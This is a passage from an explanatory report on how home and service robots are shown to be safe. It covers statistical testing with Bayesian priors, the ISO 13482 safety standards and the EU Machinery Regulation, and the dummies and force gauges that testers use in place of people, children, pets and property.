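Strigini's distinction also applies to the 15 days in which 100,000 home robots complete 3 million hours. If the robot causes 20 injuries per million hours, the company finds out from about 60 injuries. Strigini also mentions another RAND report, which favours adopting driverless cars early because roads would become safer sooner. That argument is weaker for most home robots, because a robot that loads the dishwasher does not prevent harm on the scale of the roughly 32,000 road deaths a year that Kalra and Paddock give for the United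 States.

### Starting from prior evidence

None of these calculations uses what engineers know about a robot before testing it. A robot with a well-tested force limiter gets the same 3/n bound as one without. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor start with a probability based on earlier evidence, called the prior, and update it as test results arrive.

Without a useful prior, a failure-free test gives little confidence that a system will run without failure for much longer than the test lasted. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who initially treats all failure rates as equally likely. After t failure-free hours, this observer should put the chance of another s failure-free hours at t/(t + s). The chance of another t hours is therefore 50%, and after 1,000 failure-free hours the chance of 9,000 more is 10%. In another of their examples, an observer concludes from 1,000 failure-free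 hours that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer needed to put the chance at 46% before the test began.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a more hopeful calculation. They ask the assessor how confident they are, before testing, that the design meets an engineering goal stricter than the limit they want to show. They then use the most pessimistic prior that fits the answer. Write θ for that confidence, g for the goal and p for the limit. After n hours or miles without a failure, the odds that the rate is within the limit are approximately

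θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − g))

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many death-free miles driverless cars need for 95% confidence in their safety (odds of 19 to 1), given prior confidence that the cars meet a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. If that prior confidence is 90%, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to 69 million. If it is 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million.

The same formula applies to the home robot, with a limit of one harm per million hours and a goal 100 times stricter. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the robot meets the goal needs about 755,000 harm-free hours, which ten robots could complete in under nine years instead of 34. An assessor who starts at 50% needs almost exactly the 3 million hours required by the rule of three, and one who starts at 95% needs no test.

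The main objection to the method is that its conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Even with a prior of 90%, the test only has to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1 to reach 95%, so most of the confidence was there before the test. Strigini, who worked on both the 1993 and the 2020 papers, accepts that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on confidence before it. The reply is that nobody builds such a machine without precautions, and ignoring them is also a mistake.

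Whether 90% is reasonable depends on the evidence for it. A company might cite its record. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no opinion about a development method, and sees it succeed n times out of n, should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a company needs eight earlier products that all met the strict goal. A company launching its first humanoid has none, so its probability is 50% and it is back to needing 3 million hours of testing.

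Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better source is a simple safety subsystem with no learned software, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A switch that cuts the motors on contact could justify high confidence that crushing injuries will be rare. It would not protect a pitcher that gets knocked over when the robot pulls a lamp cord, so an assessor needs a separate prior for such indirect harms, and that prior will usually be much weaker.

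The saving is also easily lost. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a single death during testing raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. That is more than the 1.15 billion required with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. A new software version also requires more testing. If the old version has completed its 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse, the new version needs 19 million more. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor has replaced direct confidence in the design with a weaker belief about how the two versions compare.

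A company that uses this method can at least publish its prior, so that others can redo the calculation with their own. A sceptic who starts out 50% confident and accepts all 755,000 harm-free hours ends up 68% confident rather than 95%.

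## What safety standards require of service robots

ISO 13482, the main safety standard for service robots, requires the manufacturer to identify what could hurt someone, reduce each danger and check each precaution separately. A manufacturer can do this without running a robot for anything like 3 million harm-free hours. For example, an engineer can check in an afternoon that a switch cuts the motors, but it would take years to count the injuries the switch prevents.

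### From a list of hazards to a finished robot

The risk assessment procedure comes from ISO 12100, the general machinery standard. For a home humanoid that makes tea, the manufacturer's engineers first set the limits of the machine: the jobs it will do, the people who will be near it, the places where it will work and how long it should last. Within those limits they list the hazards, such as the boiling kettle, an elbow joint that could trap a finger, or the robot falling over. For each hazard they estimate how bad the harm could be and how probable it is, then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

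If a risk isn't acceptable, manufacturers first try to remove the hazard by design. For example, the robot could carry cold water to a kettle on the table instead of carrying boiling water across the room. If no such change is practical, they add safety functions, such as a speed limit on the arm or a sensor that stops the robot when someone comes close. They warn the owner about any remaining risk in the manual and on labels. Design changes come first because they remove the hazard, safety functions come second because sensors sometimes fail, and warnings come last because a toddler can't read them.

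The engineers then verify each measure by inspection, measurement or trial. They may have to repeat the risk assessment, because a precaution can create a new hazard, as when an abrupt stop spills tea the robot is carrying.

*Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the public draft of the next edition of ISO 13482, applies this sequence to one hazard after another. Most of its hazard clauses have separate parts on design, safeguards, information for the user and verification. The hazards include batteries, noise, hot surfaces, loss of balance while carrying a load, wrong autonomous decisions and people who don't notice the robot. The same process applies to factory robots. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, replaced six paragraphs of guidance on risk assessment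 with a single requirement to follow ISO 12100.

Every later step depends on the initial list of hazards. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, points out that engineers have to turn each harm into a checkable requirement before any safeguard can prevent it. Crushing a cup, reaching for something that has since moved and mixing incompatible cleaning agents have different causes and need different safeguards. If engineers don't think of a hazard, such as a lamp cord caught around a pitcher, they will not estimate its risk or test for it, and the paperwork will still look complete.

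### The two editions of ISO 13482

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), the edition in force, covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots (which help a person move or lift), and robots that carry people. It excludes industrial robots, medical devices, military robots, toys, anything that flies or floats, and anything faster than 20 km/h.

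The replacement for the 2014 edition covers service robots in general, at home and at work. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, and its project page lists the draft in the approval phase. The new edition does not appear to have been published, so the 2014 edition remains the one manufacturers can cite. The details below about the new edition come from the 2024 draft, and the committee may have changed some of them after the vote on it.

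The draft drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that ride in lifts. Its list of exclusions is also longer, and includes driverless industrial trucks, autonomous cargo carriers, and lawn mowers and cleaning robots that have their own standards, such as robot vacuums. A humanoid that vacuums and also cooks would still be covered, because the draft applies to any robot with at least one intended use within its scope.

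The draft also has no requirements for service robots that take part in road traffic, so Starship could not have used it to determine how reliably its robot should read a pedestrian signal before entering the crossing in Tallinn. ISO leaves autonomous cargo carriers to a separate standard, IEC 63281-2-2.

The two editions also differ on animals and property. The 2014 scope is mainly about people but includes domestic animals and property "where appropriate" as safety-related objects. The equivalent sentence in the 2024 draft limits the scope "primarily to human safety" and mentions neither. The word "primarily" does not exclude them, so a careful manufacturer may still assess whether its robot could hurt a cat. But if the published edition keeps this wording, buyers will have less reason to assume that a compliant robot is safe around animals and belongings.

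The committee has lacked data even on people. The 2014 edition warns that no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in a collision existed at the time. Its introduction suggests that later editions might include fuller figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women (ISO, 2014). Two older standards give figures for how fast people approach a machine and for body dimensions, and a footnote tells readers to consider whether these suit a robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children". The draft from ten years later has the same footnote. ISO now has a working group on biomechanical data for physical contact between people and robots.

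### How a manufacturer checks compliance

ISO/TR 23482-1, a companion report from ISO (2020), describes tests for the 2014 edition. Testers measure noise, surface temperature and the voltage on parts that a user can touch. They drive the robot up and down slopes, over steps and across gaps to see whether it tips over. They make it collide with instruments that estimate injury, and may first disconnect its obstacle sensor so that it hits them. Other tests check how far from an obstacle or a drop the robot stops, whether it withstands electromagnetic interference, and what it does when it loses contact with its remote control.

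Unless the manufacturer specifies otherwise, the tests take place at 10 to 30 °C and no more than 80% humidity, on a floor with good grip. These conditions are typical indoors, but a bathroom can be more humid after a shower, and wet tiles are much more slippery. The report includes a separate test for slippery surfaces and calls for worst-case conditions where they apply.

The manufacturer chooses which tests to run based on its own risk assessment, and may substitute other tests. This flexibility makes sense for a report that covers both exoskeletons and tray-carrying robots, but a hazard that the risk assessment misses can go untested.

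A couple of measurements are enough for some properties. The voltage test takes place once on a new robot and once on a worn one, and a casing that is safe to touch one day will probably be safe the next. Object recognition needs more trials because each home contains new objects. By the rule of three, a robot that recognises a cat in 30 trials out of 30 could still miss as many as one cat in ten. The report's chapter on autonomous decisions contains a single test, of object identification, which takes up about a page, compared with about twelve for stability while travelling. The test has a principle, apparatus and procedure but, unlike the noise and temperature tests, no clause with pass/fail criteria.

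ISO acknowledged in the report that these methods were new and that few laboratories had tried them. There were too few suitable test facilities for a formal round robin, in which several laboratories run the same test to see whether their results agree. ISO therefore advised users to apply the tests "with care".

### Performance levels

A safety function such as "stop when the bumper is pressed" relies on a switch, wiring, a controller and a relay that cuts power to the motors. Any of these can fail. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect anyone, for example a switch that no longer responds. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, grades functions by their average rate of dangerous failures per hour. The last column of this table applies those rates to a fleet of 100,000 home robots that together run 73 million hours a year.

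| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 730 to 7,300 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 219 to 730 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 73 to 219 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 7 to 73 |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | Fewer than 8 |

Injuries should be rarer than these figures, because a broken bumper leads to injury only if the robot runs into someone before anyone notices the fault.

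Engineers can use a chart in ISO 13849-1 to decide which level a function needs. The level depends on whether the injury could be serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard often or for long periods, and whether it is hard for them to get out of the way. A function needs level e if all three are true and level a if none are. A function that keeps a kettle away from a toddler would need level e if the child is usually nearby, and level d if the child is seldom there. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 bases the required level on similar factors and sets out performance requirements for safety functions in a mandatory annex.

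Manufacturers calculate the failure rate rather than observe it. A single-channel system that runs for an average of 100 years (876,000 hours) before a dangerous failure has about 1.14 such failures per million hours, which meets only level c. To reach level d, engineers usually add a second channel or automatic self-checks. A second channel helps only if the two don't fail together, which was Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying failure rates. ISO 13849-1 addresses this with a checklist. Designers get points for measures such as separating the wiring and using different technologies in each channel, and need at least 65 out of 100. The checklist is sensible engineering, but the score doesn't measure how often both channels fail together.

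### When a working sensor misses something

Level d requires the safety function to fail less than once in a million hours. This requirement does not limit how often the robot does damage, because a robot can cause considerable damage while every part of that function works as designed.

Suppose a robot's stop function has five dangerous failures per 10 million hours, comfortably within level d. The robot passes a glass table once every 500 hours, and its sensor, though working correctly, misses the glass one time in a hundred. The robot will then hit a table once every 50,000 hours, or 200 times per 10 million hours, which is 40 times the rate of dangerous failures. Even if every dangerous failure broke something, upgrading the stop function to level e, with half a failure per 10 million hours, would reduce the combined total only from 205 to 200.5, or about 2%.

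The accident in Tallinn may have been of this kind. According to Starship, the robot misread the signal, so it could have entered the crossing without any component failing.

Standards committees know that a system can work as designed and still cause harm because its design falls short. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for such hazards in driving systems, which arise, for example, when a camera misreads an unusual object. Unlike the 2014 edition, the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 refers to IEC/TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people. This should help more with detecting people than with protecting property such as a glass table.

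Performance levels also have little to do with property. The chart in ISO 13849-1 uses the severity of an injury to a person, so a function that protects only furniture has no required level. The learned policy that moves the arm usually has no level either, because engineers assign levels to safety functions, and the policy carries out a task such as making tea. *Physical AI* treats evidence about a learned policy or a safety filter as evidence about one component, and says that an assessor has to judge whether the complete robot complies with a standard in its operating conditions.

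### Other standards, and robots that have to balance

Several neighbouring standards cover machines that ISO 13482 leaves out, or hazards that it treats only in part.

| Standard | Robots covered | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless trucks in warehouses and factories | Rules for preparing the zones where trucks run, and required performance levels for their safety functions |
| IEC 63327 | Automatic floor cleaners for commercial use | Requirements specific to machines such as scrubbers and sweepers |
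| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, chiefly in North America | Fire and electric shock, alongside injury from moving parts |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots | New classes of robot with test methods, rules for working beside people, and cybersecurity |
| ISO 25785-1 (in preparation) | Industrial mobile robots that must balance | Loss of balance and falls |

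Russia's version of the warehouse standard, described in Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 60.6.2.2-2025* (2025), does not cover remote-controlled trucks. A similar exclusion in a home standard could leave out some home humanoids, since remote operators still do part of their work.

Robots that must balance pose a problem because most machinery standards treat stopping as the safe response. If a robot arm bolted to the floor loses power, its brakes hold it still, but a walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person it stopped to protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes an attempt to make a humanoid's work area safe with conventional parts, including an emergency stop, a fail-safe controller and a light curtain, which is a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone crosses it. This external equipment was capable of performance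 level e, but the researchers did not certify the robot's own reaction to the stop signal. They presented their work as a feasibility study because no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids yet existed.

Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International ranks stability as the first safety concern for humanoids. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather says that no current standard fully addresses the risks of dynamic balance. Prather also led a study group of more than 60 people at the engineering association IEEE. The group met for over a year and, according to The Robot Report, called for work on balance, falls and ways to predict risk. ISO has a working group on industrial robots that balance. Humanoid Liability, a website about legal risks, dates a draft of ISO 25785-1 to May 2025 and estimates 18 to 36 months until completion, which would mean between November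 2026 and May 2028. The standard will apply to workplaces, so it will not cover humanoids in homes.

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. The expected success rate for gripping objects that deform or break easily is at least 85%. The standards also include a specification for a shared simulation platform, so that different companies can compare results. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on movement, describes the figures as a minimum standard. A robot that handles 20 delicate objects a day could fail to grip three of them and still meet the 85% figure. That figure doesn't distinguish failed grips that break the object from those that leave it intact.

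### What gives a standard legal force

ISO can't make anyone follow its standards. They have legal effect when a law refers to them, a customer writes them into a contract, or a court uses them to judge whether a manufacturer took enough care.

EU law sets broad safety requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities assume that a product that complies with it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary (the "presumption of conformity"). A manufacturer may demonstrate compliance with the law in another way, but following the standard is usually easier. The catalogue entry for the draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), links it to both the Machinery Directive of 2006 and the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027.

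The Regulation has new rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as that behaviour changes after sale. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must record data on safety-related decisions, which must be available for a year. It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.

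The term "defined task" fits a palletising robot better than a robot whose owner may ask for anything. The manufacturer of a home humanoid could define the task as "household chores", which would exclude very little, or list the permitted chores and have the robot refuse all others. Listing the chores would do more for safety but would appeal less to buyers.

Manufacturers may assess compliance themselves for most machinery, but the Regulation requires an outside body to assess it when a self-evolving system that uses machine learning performs a safety function. A humanoid may therefore avoid that requirement if a conventional circuit limits the force of its arms, even though a learned policy moves them and determines whether the robot pulls a lamp cord. It is also debatable whether a neural network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

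Many home robots may fall outside the Machinery Regulation. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover, such as a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi. Manufacturers and authorities will have to settle whether a humanoid that washes dishes is also a household appliance. The radio-equipment rules require protection of people, domestic animals and property, and the Machinery Regulation also covers domestic animals and property where appropriate. European law is broader on this point than the 2024 draft of ISO 13482, so a manufacturer could follow the new standard closely and still have legal duties to protect domestic animals.

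### Can a home have limits?

Defenders of risk assessment can argue that a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. A list written in 2014 would not have covered a robot that takes spoken instructions and works out the movements itself. In its introduction to the 2014 edition, ISO argues that protective measures have to differ from robot to robot because the hazards and their risks do. Engineers can also use risk assessment to deal with a hazard before it has hurt anyone, which they can't do with accident statistics. ISO publishes a separate guide for manufacturers new to the method.

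The method has wide support in industry. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the ISO group responsible for industrial robots, said that its standards have "immense global acceptance", according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). This acceptance suggests that manufacturers can sell robots that meet the standards, but it doesn't show that the standards reduce injuries. She also said that standards have to keep pace with automation. The ISO 10218 revision took nearly eight years, while a home robot may receive new software every week.

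Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the approach fails in homes. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he says that designers of industrial robots can usually limit the task, the workspace and the people involved. A home robot meets children, visitors, pets and clutter, which Lee doesn't consider edge cases: "Those are the baseline." People also react to the robot, and it then responds to their reactions. A grandmother who steps back to let it pass may step into the path of its other arm, a danger that testing the robot alone would miss.

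Lee also objects that ISO 13482 has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from this relationship. The draft does contain requirements, verification clauses and a mandatory annex on safety functions, and ISO does not enforce its standards, so the objection would be too broad if applied to the whole standard. It looks stronger for the hazards Lee has in mind, because ISO's report on test methods has only one page on autonomous decisions. Lee also asks whose gait and whose judgement count as normal, and says that older people, often the main intended users, have no systematic place in the working groups. The footnote about elderly people and children, which has not changed in ten years, supports that concern.

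Sárosi's review found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that sells data services to robot developers, says humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems needed to learn from unexpected situations. Cass has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but service robots clearly work in less controlled settings than factory robots. ISO's working draft of common rules for industrial and service robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, describes an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, while people of any age or ability may use a service robot.

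A factory also has an employer who can train workers and rope off an aisle. *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (Automation World, 2026) describes an American standard of September 2026 devoted to the responsibilities of companies that use industrial mobile robots. Few homeowners will take on equivalent duties, and young children who visit are not able to.

Lee concludes that tighter limits would make home robots less useful, and that a robot which is safe only with healthy adults in standard rooms isn't really a domestic humanoid. Whether it counts as one is partly a matter of definition, but a robot that folds laundry and doesn't handle hot pans would still be worth having in many homes. Its manufacturer could let it handle pans later, once there was evidence that it could do so safely. The robot would need limits it can enforce itself, such as a weight it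 won't lift or a room it won't enter, because it can't control who visits.

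## Test objects and force gauges that stand in for people, animals and belongings

Testers should drive a robot at a stand-in, not a person, to check whether it stops for people. ISO's report on test methods advises laboratories to keep everyone away from the robot during hazardous tests where possible, and to use dummies instead. Dummies also make tests easier to repeat, because a cylinder is the same width in every laboratory and doesn't move when the robot gets close.

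A valid substitute makes the robot respond as it would to the real thing. In a detection test, it must produce similar readings on the robot's sensor, which may work very differently from a human eye. In a collision test, it must have roughly the weight and springiness of the body part it represents. One object rarely meets both requirements. A steel post wrapped in black cloth may produce the same laser scanner readings as a trouser leg, but steel doesn't give way as a human calf does, so the measured collision force would be too high.

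### Cylinders for scanners, people for cameras

Many warehouse trucks and large cleaning robots detect people with a laser scanner, which sends out infrared light and measures what comes back. According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, the test pieces in the 2018 edition of IEC 61496-3, the standard for these scanners, are cylinders and cones that represent a whole body, a lower limb or another body part. Testers cover them with a black material that reflects 1.8% of the light, about as much as black corduroy trousers. They also use a white material that reflects 80 to 90%, and a retro-reflective one that sends light straight back to the scanner, like the strips on a safety vest.

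A white surface that reflects 90% of the light returns 50 times as much as a black one that reflects 1.8%. Returning light weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so a scanner that can just detect the black cylinder at 4 metres could detect the white one at about 28 metres. A laboratory that used only white cylinders would badly overestimate how well the scanner protects someone in dark trousers. The black cylinder also has to be dark in infrared. *Safety Scanner calibration*, a product page from Acktar, which sells the coatings, lists a required reflectance of 1.6 to 2.0% at the scanner's wavelength. Cloth that looks black in daylight may reflect much more at that wavelength.

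ISO 3691-4 tests driverless warehouse trucks with standing and lying cylinders that reflect 2 to 6% of light. The truck has to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, according to *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from the testing company TÜV Rheinland. The older European standard required only that the detection system send a signal that let the brakes stop the truck. Testers now have to check the sensor, controller and brakes together, so a truck with a good scanner but worn brakes should fail.

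Cylinders are much less useful for testing a camera system that recognises people by their shape. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), from the certification network of Germany's statutory accident insurers, covers such systems on construction and farm machines. Testers put a plain cylinder, 40 to 50 cm wide and up to a metre tall, in at least ten positions. The system fails if it ever classifies the cylinder as a person. A real person then stands or kneels in at least 20 positions, with and without a helmet and high-visibility vest, and the system has to detect them every time.

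A laser scanner must therefore react to a cylinder, whereas this camera system must not mistake one for a person. A home robot with a learned vision system might sensibly treat the cylinder as a post and drive close to it, so the test would show little about how the robot behaves near a toddler. Testing with real people solves that problem but limits what testers can do, and DGUV Test requires the machine to be stationary. There are also few trials. Twenty positions and two outfits make at least 40, and by the rule of three, a system with a perfect score in 40 trials could still have a miss rate of up to about 7%. If the same person takes part in every trial, the results show little about how well the system detects people who look different.

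Better dummies are possible. ISO (2020) specifies how the dummy cyclists that carmakers use must appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and includes a child of six or seven. nlfnorm.cz, a Czech database of product rules, describes a simpler test body for cameras on machinery, a 1.6-metre cylinder with a head and feet painted on. This is enough for a human operator looking at a monitor, but a neural network might not classify it as a person.

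### Who and what the standard objects leave out

Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that existing test objects imitate adults' legs, but not children, walking aids such as poles, or things that are hard for sensors to detect. The industrial standards also cover harm to only one person at a time, not to a group. DGUV Test requires the real person in its test to be between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall, which excludes most primary-school children.

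The test objects also don't move. TÜV Rheinland lists people who approach a truck or step sideways into its path as outside the scope of the 2020 standard. For example, a robot that travels at 1 metre per second, detects obstacles 2 metres ahead and needs half a second to stop would stop well short of a stationary cylinder. But a dog detected at the same distance and running towards the robot at 5 metres per second would reach it in a third of a second, while the robot was still moving.

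The committees did not write these standards for homes or parks. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition of the warehouse standard, excludes trucks intended for public zones. The current scanner standard, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), has no tests for outdoor use and doesn't cover telling one kind of object from another. It applies to scanners whose smallest detectable object is between 30 and 200 mm wide, so a scanner can meet it and still miss a phone cable or a cat's tail. It also notes that protecting products from damage may require different specifications, because products may be made of materials unlike human bodies and clothing.

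Some equipment for protecting workers is designed to ignore animals or can easily miss them. DGUV Test requires that users be able to switch off any recognition of animals, presumably because digger drivers would start to ignore warnings if birds kept triggering them. A household robot, however, needs to recognise pets. Sensors can also miss animals that are close to the floor. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, discusses a sensor mounted above an industrial robot arm. Its detection zone can't extend to the floor, or the floor itself would count as an obstacle, but if the zone starts more than 200 mm up, someone may get in underneath undetected. A sleeping cat could fit entirely below that height.

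Testers could build a cat dummy from fake fur and tow it across the floor. To check that the dummy is a fair substitute, they could let a real cat wander past a robot with its motors switched off and compare the sensor readings with those from the dummy. This would show whether the dummy's fur was too bright in infrared or its tail too thick, without putting an animal at risk.

### Three robots in Germany

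Memmesheimer and colleagues made new test pieces for some of the people and objects that had none. Their study covered three robots sold in Germany. Pepper, a humanoid 120 cm tall, recommended books in a library in Duisburg. An Angsa robot picked cigarette butts and bottle caps out of lawns, and an Adlatus robot swept a pedestrian underpass at Ulm's main station.

The project consisted of seven events. At a workshop in Bonn in December 2023, robot developers, psychologists, economists and safety experts agreed on what to measure. Each robot then had a one-day evaluation under controlled conditions in November 2024 and another in public in May or June 2025. The experts set a pass/fail criterion for each safety test in advance. They dropped electrical safety because they could not test it properly during such an event.

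The park robot posed the most unusual hazards. It might push over a charcoal grill and scatter the embers, or collect somebody's medical supplies as litter. It could also cause a fall by failing to detect a hiking pole. The panel chose four test pieces, looking for ones that represented the robot's surroundings, came in standard sizes and were quick to set up.

| Stands in for | Shape and size | Surface |
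|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, standing | 1 m tall, 12 cm wide in the upper half, tapering to 4.5 cm at the ground | Molleton (a cloth that reflects little light) or denim |
| Five-year-old, squatting | Cylinder 50 cm tall and 30 cm wide | Molleton or denim |
| Hiking pole | Pipe 125 cm long and 2 cm wide | Molleton or denim |
| Leg of a charcoal grill | Pipe 55 cm long and 1.1 cm wide | Chrome |

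On a patch of artificial lawn in Stuttgart, the robot's camera, which measures distance as well as colour, detected the test pieces "in most instances". It missed the chrome grill leg in at least one trial, shown in a photograph in the paper. Like a mirror, chrome can reflect light away from a sensor, and the leg is a pipe so thin that safety-rated laser scanners also have difficulty detecting it. Memmesheimer and colleagues do not report the number of trials, so it is unclear how often the camera misses the leg.

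The camera was also not part of any safety function, although it stopped the robot in front of the dummy child. The only certified protection against a collision was the bumper, and an onlooker in the park could not have known this.

The other two robots were simpler to assess. The underpass robot had a certified laser scanner. It stopped for a black cylinder, and it also stopped when it came to the top of a flight of stairs and when someone pressed the emergency stop. Pepper stayed attached to its charger throughout, so the panel saw little to test.

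The original plan was to check safety again during the public trials, but the panel stopped checking after the controlled round. Memmesheimer and colleagues say this was because nobody had changed the robots and because safety testing in real scenarios was out of scope. They also admit that the panel and the robots' developers struggled to test safety beyond stairs and obstacle detection.

The first reason seems to conflict with another passage in the paper, according to which the robots were continuously developed and nobody systematically recorded their software versions. The safety hardware may have stayed the same, but even an unchanged robot can behave differently in new surroundings. The underpass robot removed all ten coffee spills in the controlled round, but in the public trial it spread the coffee over the floor. The panel recorded this as poor cleaning, although a wet floor in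 a railway station is also a slipping hazard. Under "interaction quality", the panel noted that the park robot sometimes turned so sharply that people had to get out of its way quickly, which a tester would not discover by only placing cylinders in front of the robot.

### How hard the robot hits

The panel tested the park robot's bumper by driving it into four measuring devices at a target speed of 0.3 metres per second. Each device had a spring about as stiff as a particular part of the body and a sensor that recorded the force over time. By comparing the peak force with how far each spring compressed, the panel could estimate how far the robot would press into firmer or softer parts of the body before it stopped. The measurements were usable only for the autonomous mode. Under remote control, the robot drove faster and exceeded the acceptable force. The same could happen with a home humanoid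 that a remote operator takes over for difficult chores, so testers need to measure both modes.

The limits for acceptable contact usually come from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) explains that the specification sets force and pressure limits for each region of the body, and that a robot must either avoid collisions or stay below those limits. Both limits are necessary because the same force produces more pressure on a smaller area. A push of 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram bag, is mild when it comes from a padded panel of 50 square centimetres, because the pressure is only 2 newtons per square centimetre. The same push from a metal corner of 0.2 square centimetres produces 500 newtons per square centimetre. Testers can measure pressure with a film that changes colour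 most where the pressure is highest.

The specification also has a formula for estimating the force before anyone builds a test rig. It treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k, in newtons per metre. If the robot's speed relative to the person is v, the peak force is

F = v × √(k × m)

where m combines the two masses: robot mass × body mass ÷ (robot mass + body mass). For an adult's lower leg, the specification uses a stiffness of 60,000 and a body mass of 75 kg. A 20-kilogram robot moving at 0.3 metres per second would hit it with a peak force of 292 newtons, above the limit of 260 for a brief blow. A soft bumper that reduces the combined stiffness to 15,000 halves the force to 146 newtons, and the robot passes. At 0.6 metres per second the force is back to 292 and it fails, even with the bumper. The formula ignores the push of the motors, which matters when a robot keeps driving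 against someone it has trapped. For a trapped lower leg the limit is 130 newtons.

A collision test can also move the dummy instead of the robot. In *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017), researchers mounted a mass on a slide to represent a leg and took the figure of 10 kilograms from car crash testing. A falling weight accelerated the mass into the robot while cameras tracked the mass and the robot. This reproduces someone walking into a robot, which the stationary gauges in Stuttgart could not do.

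### Toddlers and cats

The pressure limits are based largely on an experiment at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The specification sets each limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded values, so about three-quarters of the volunteers would already have felt some pain at the limit. That may be acceptable for a trained worker who can step back. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve the same experiment on toddlers, and cats can't report when they start to feel pain.

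Scaling the adult numbers down by body weight doesn't solve the problem. A 12-kilogram toddler who is free to move gets pushed away more easily than an adult, so at the same stiffness the robot with the soft bumper would hit the child with about 101 newtons instead of 146. The collision would look milder on the gauge, but the toddler is more likely to fall over, and a wall behind the child raises the force to 164 newtons. A bumper at the height of an adult's shin can also reach the face of a toddler sitting on the floor, and even for adults the limit for the face is 65 newtons, with no higher allowance for a brief blow.

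The most likely injury to a pet may come from a wheel rolling over it rather than from a collision. Each wheel of a 20-kilogram, four-wheeled robot presses down with about 49 newtons, and a gauge in front of the bumper would not detect that force if a wheel rolled onto a cat's tail. Testers could measure it with a thin pressure sensor under the wheel, but there is no agreed limit to compare the reading with. Until there is one, testers can determine which of two robots presses less hard, and manufacturers can aim to avoid contact with animals altogether, but neither can say that a given force is harmless to a cat.

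ISO's report describes one alternative to asking people about pain, in which testers inspect artificial tissue and pieces of surrogate skin for damage after a test. In principle, a laboratory could make thinner surrogate skin to represent a baby or an elderly person. It would need evidence that the material tears or bruises at the same load as that person's skin, which is difficult to obtain for the same ethical reasons.

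### Cords, steps and vases

A home robot with arms could meet every force limit for people and still knock over vases, because a force that is harmless to a person can easily destroy property. A sideways push of 1.3 newtons at the rim is enough to tip over a 1-kilogram vase that is 30 cm tall with a base 8 cm wide. That is about one two-hundredth of the force permitted in a blow to an adult's shin. A robot vacuum that nudges the same vase near the floor will probably slide it instead.

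Testers can replace a real vase with a wooden copy that has the same height, weight, base and grip on the table. The copy will tip at the same push, and they can use it hundreds of times. To show whether a gripper squeezes glass too hard, the copy would need a force sensor inside. To test whether the robot can detect glass, the copy would also have to be transparent, since cameras and laser scanners may fail to detect glass. This may have happened with the delivery robots that broke bus shelters.

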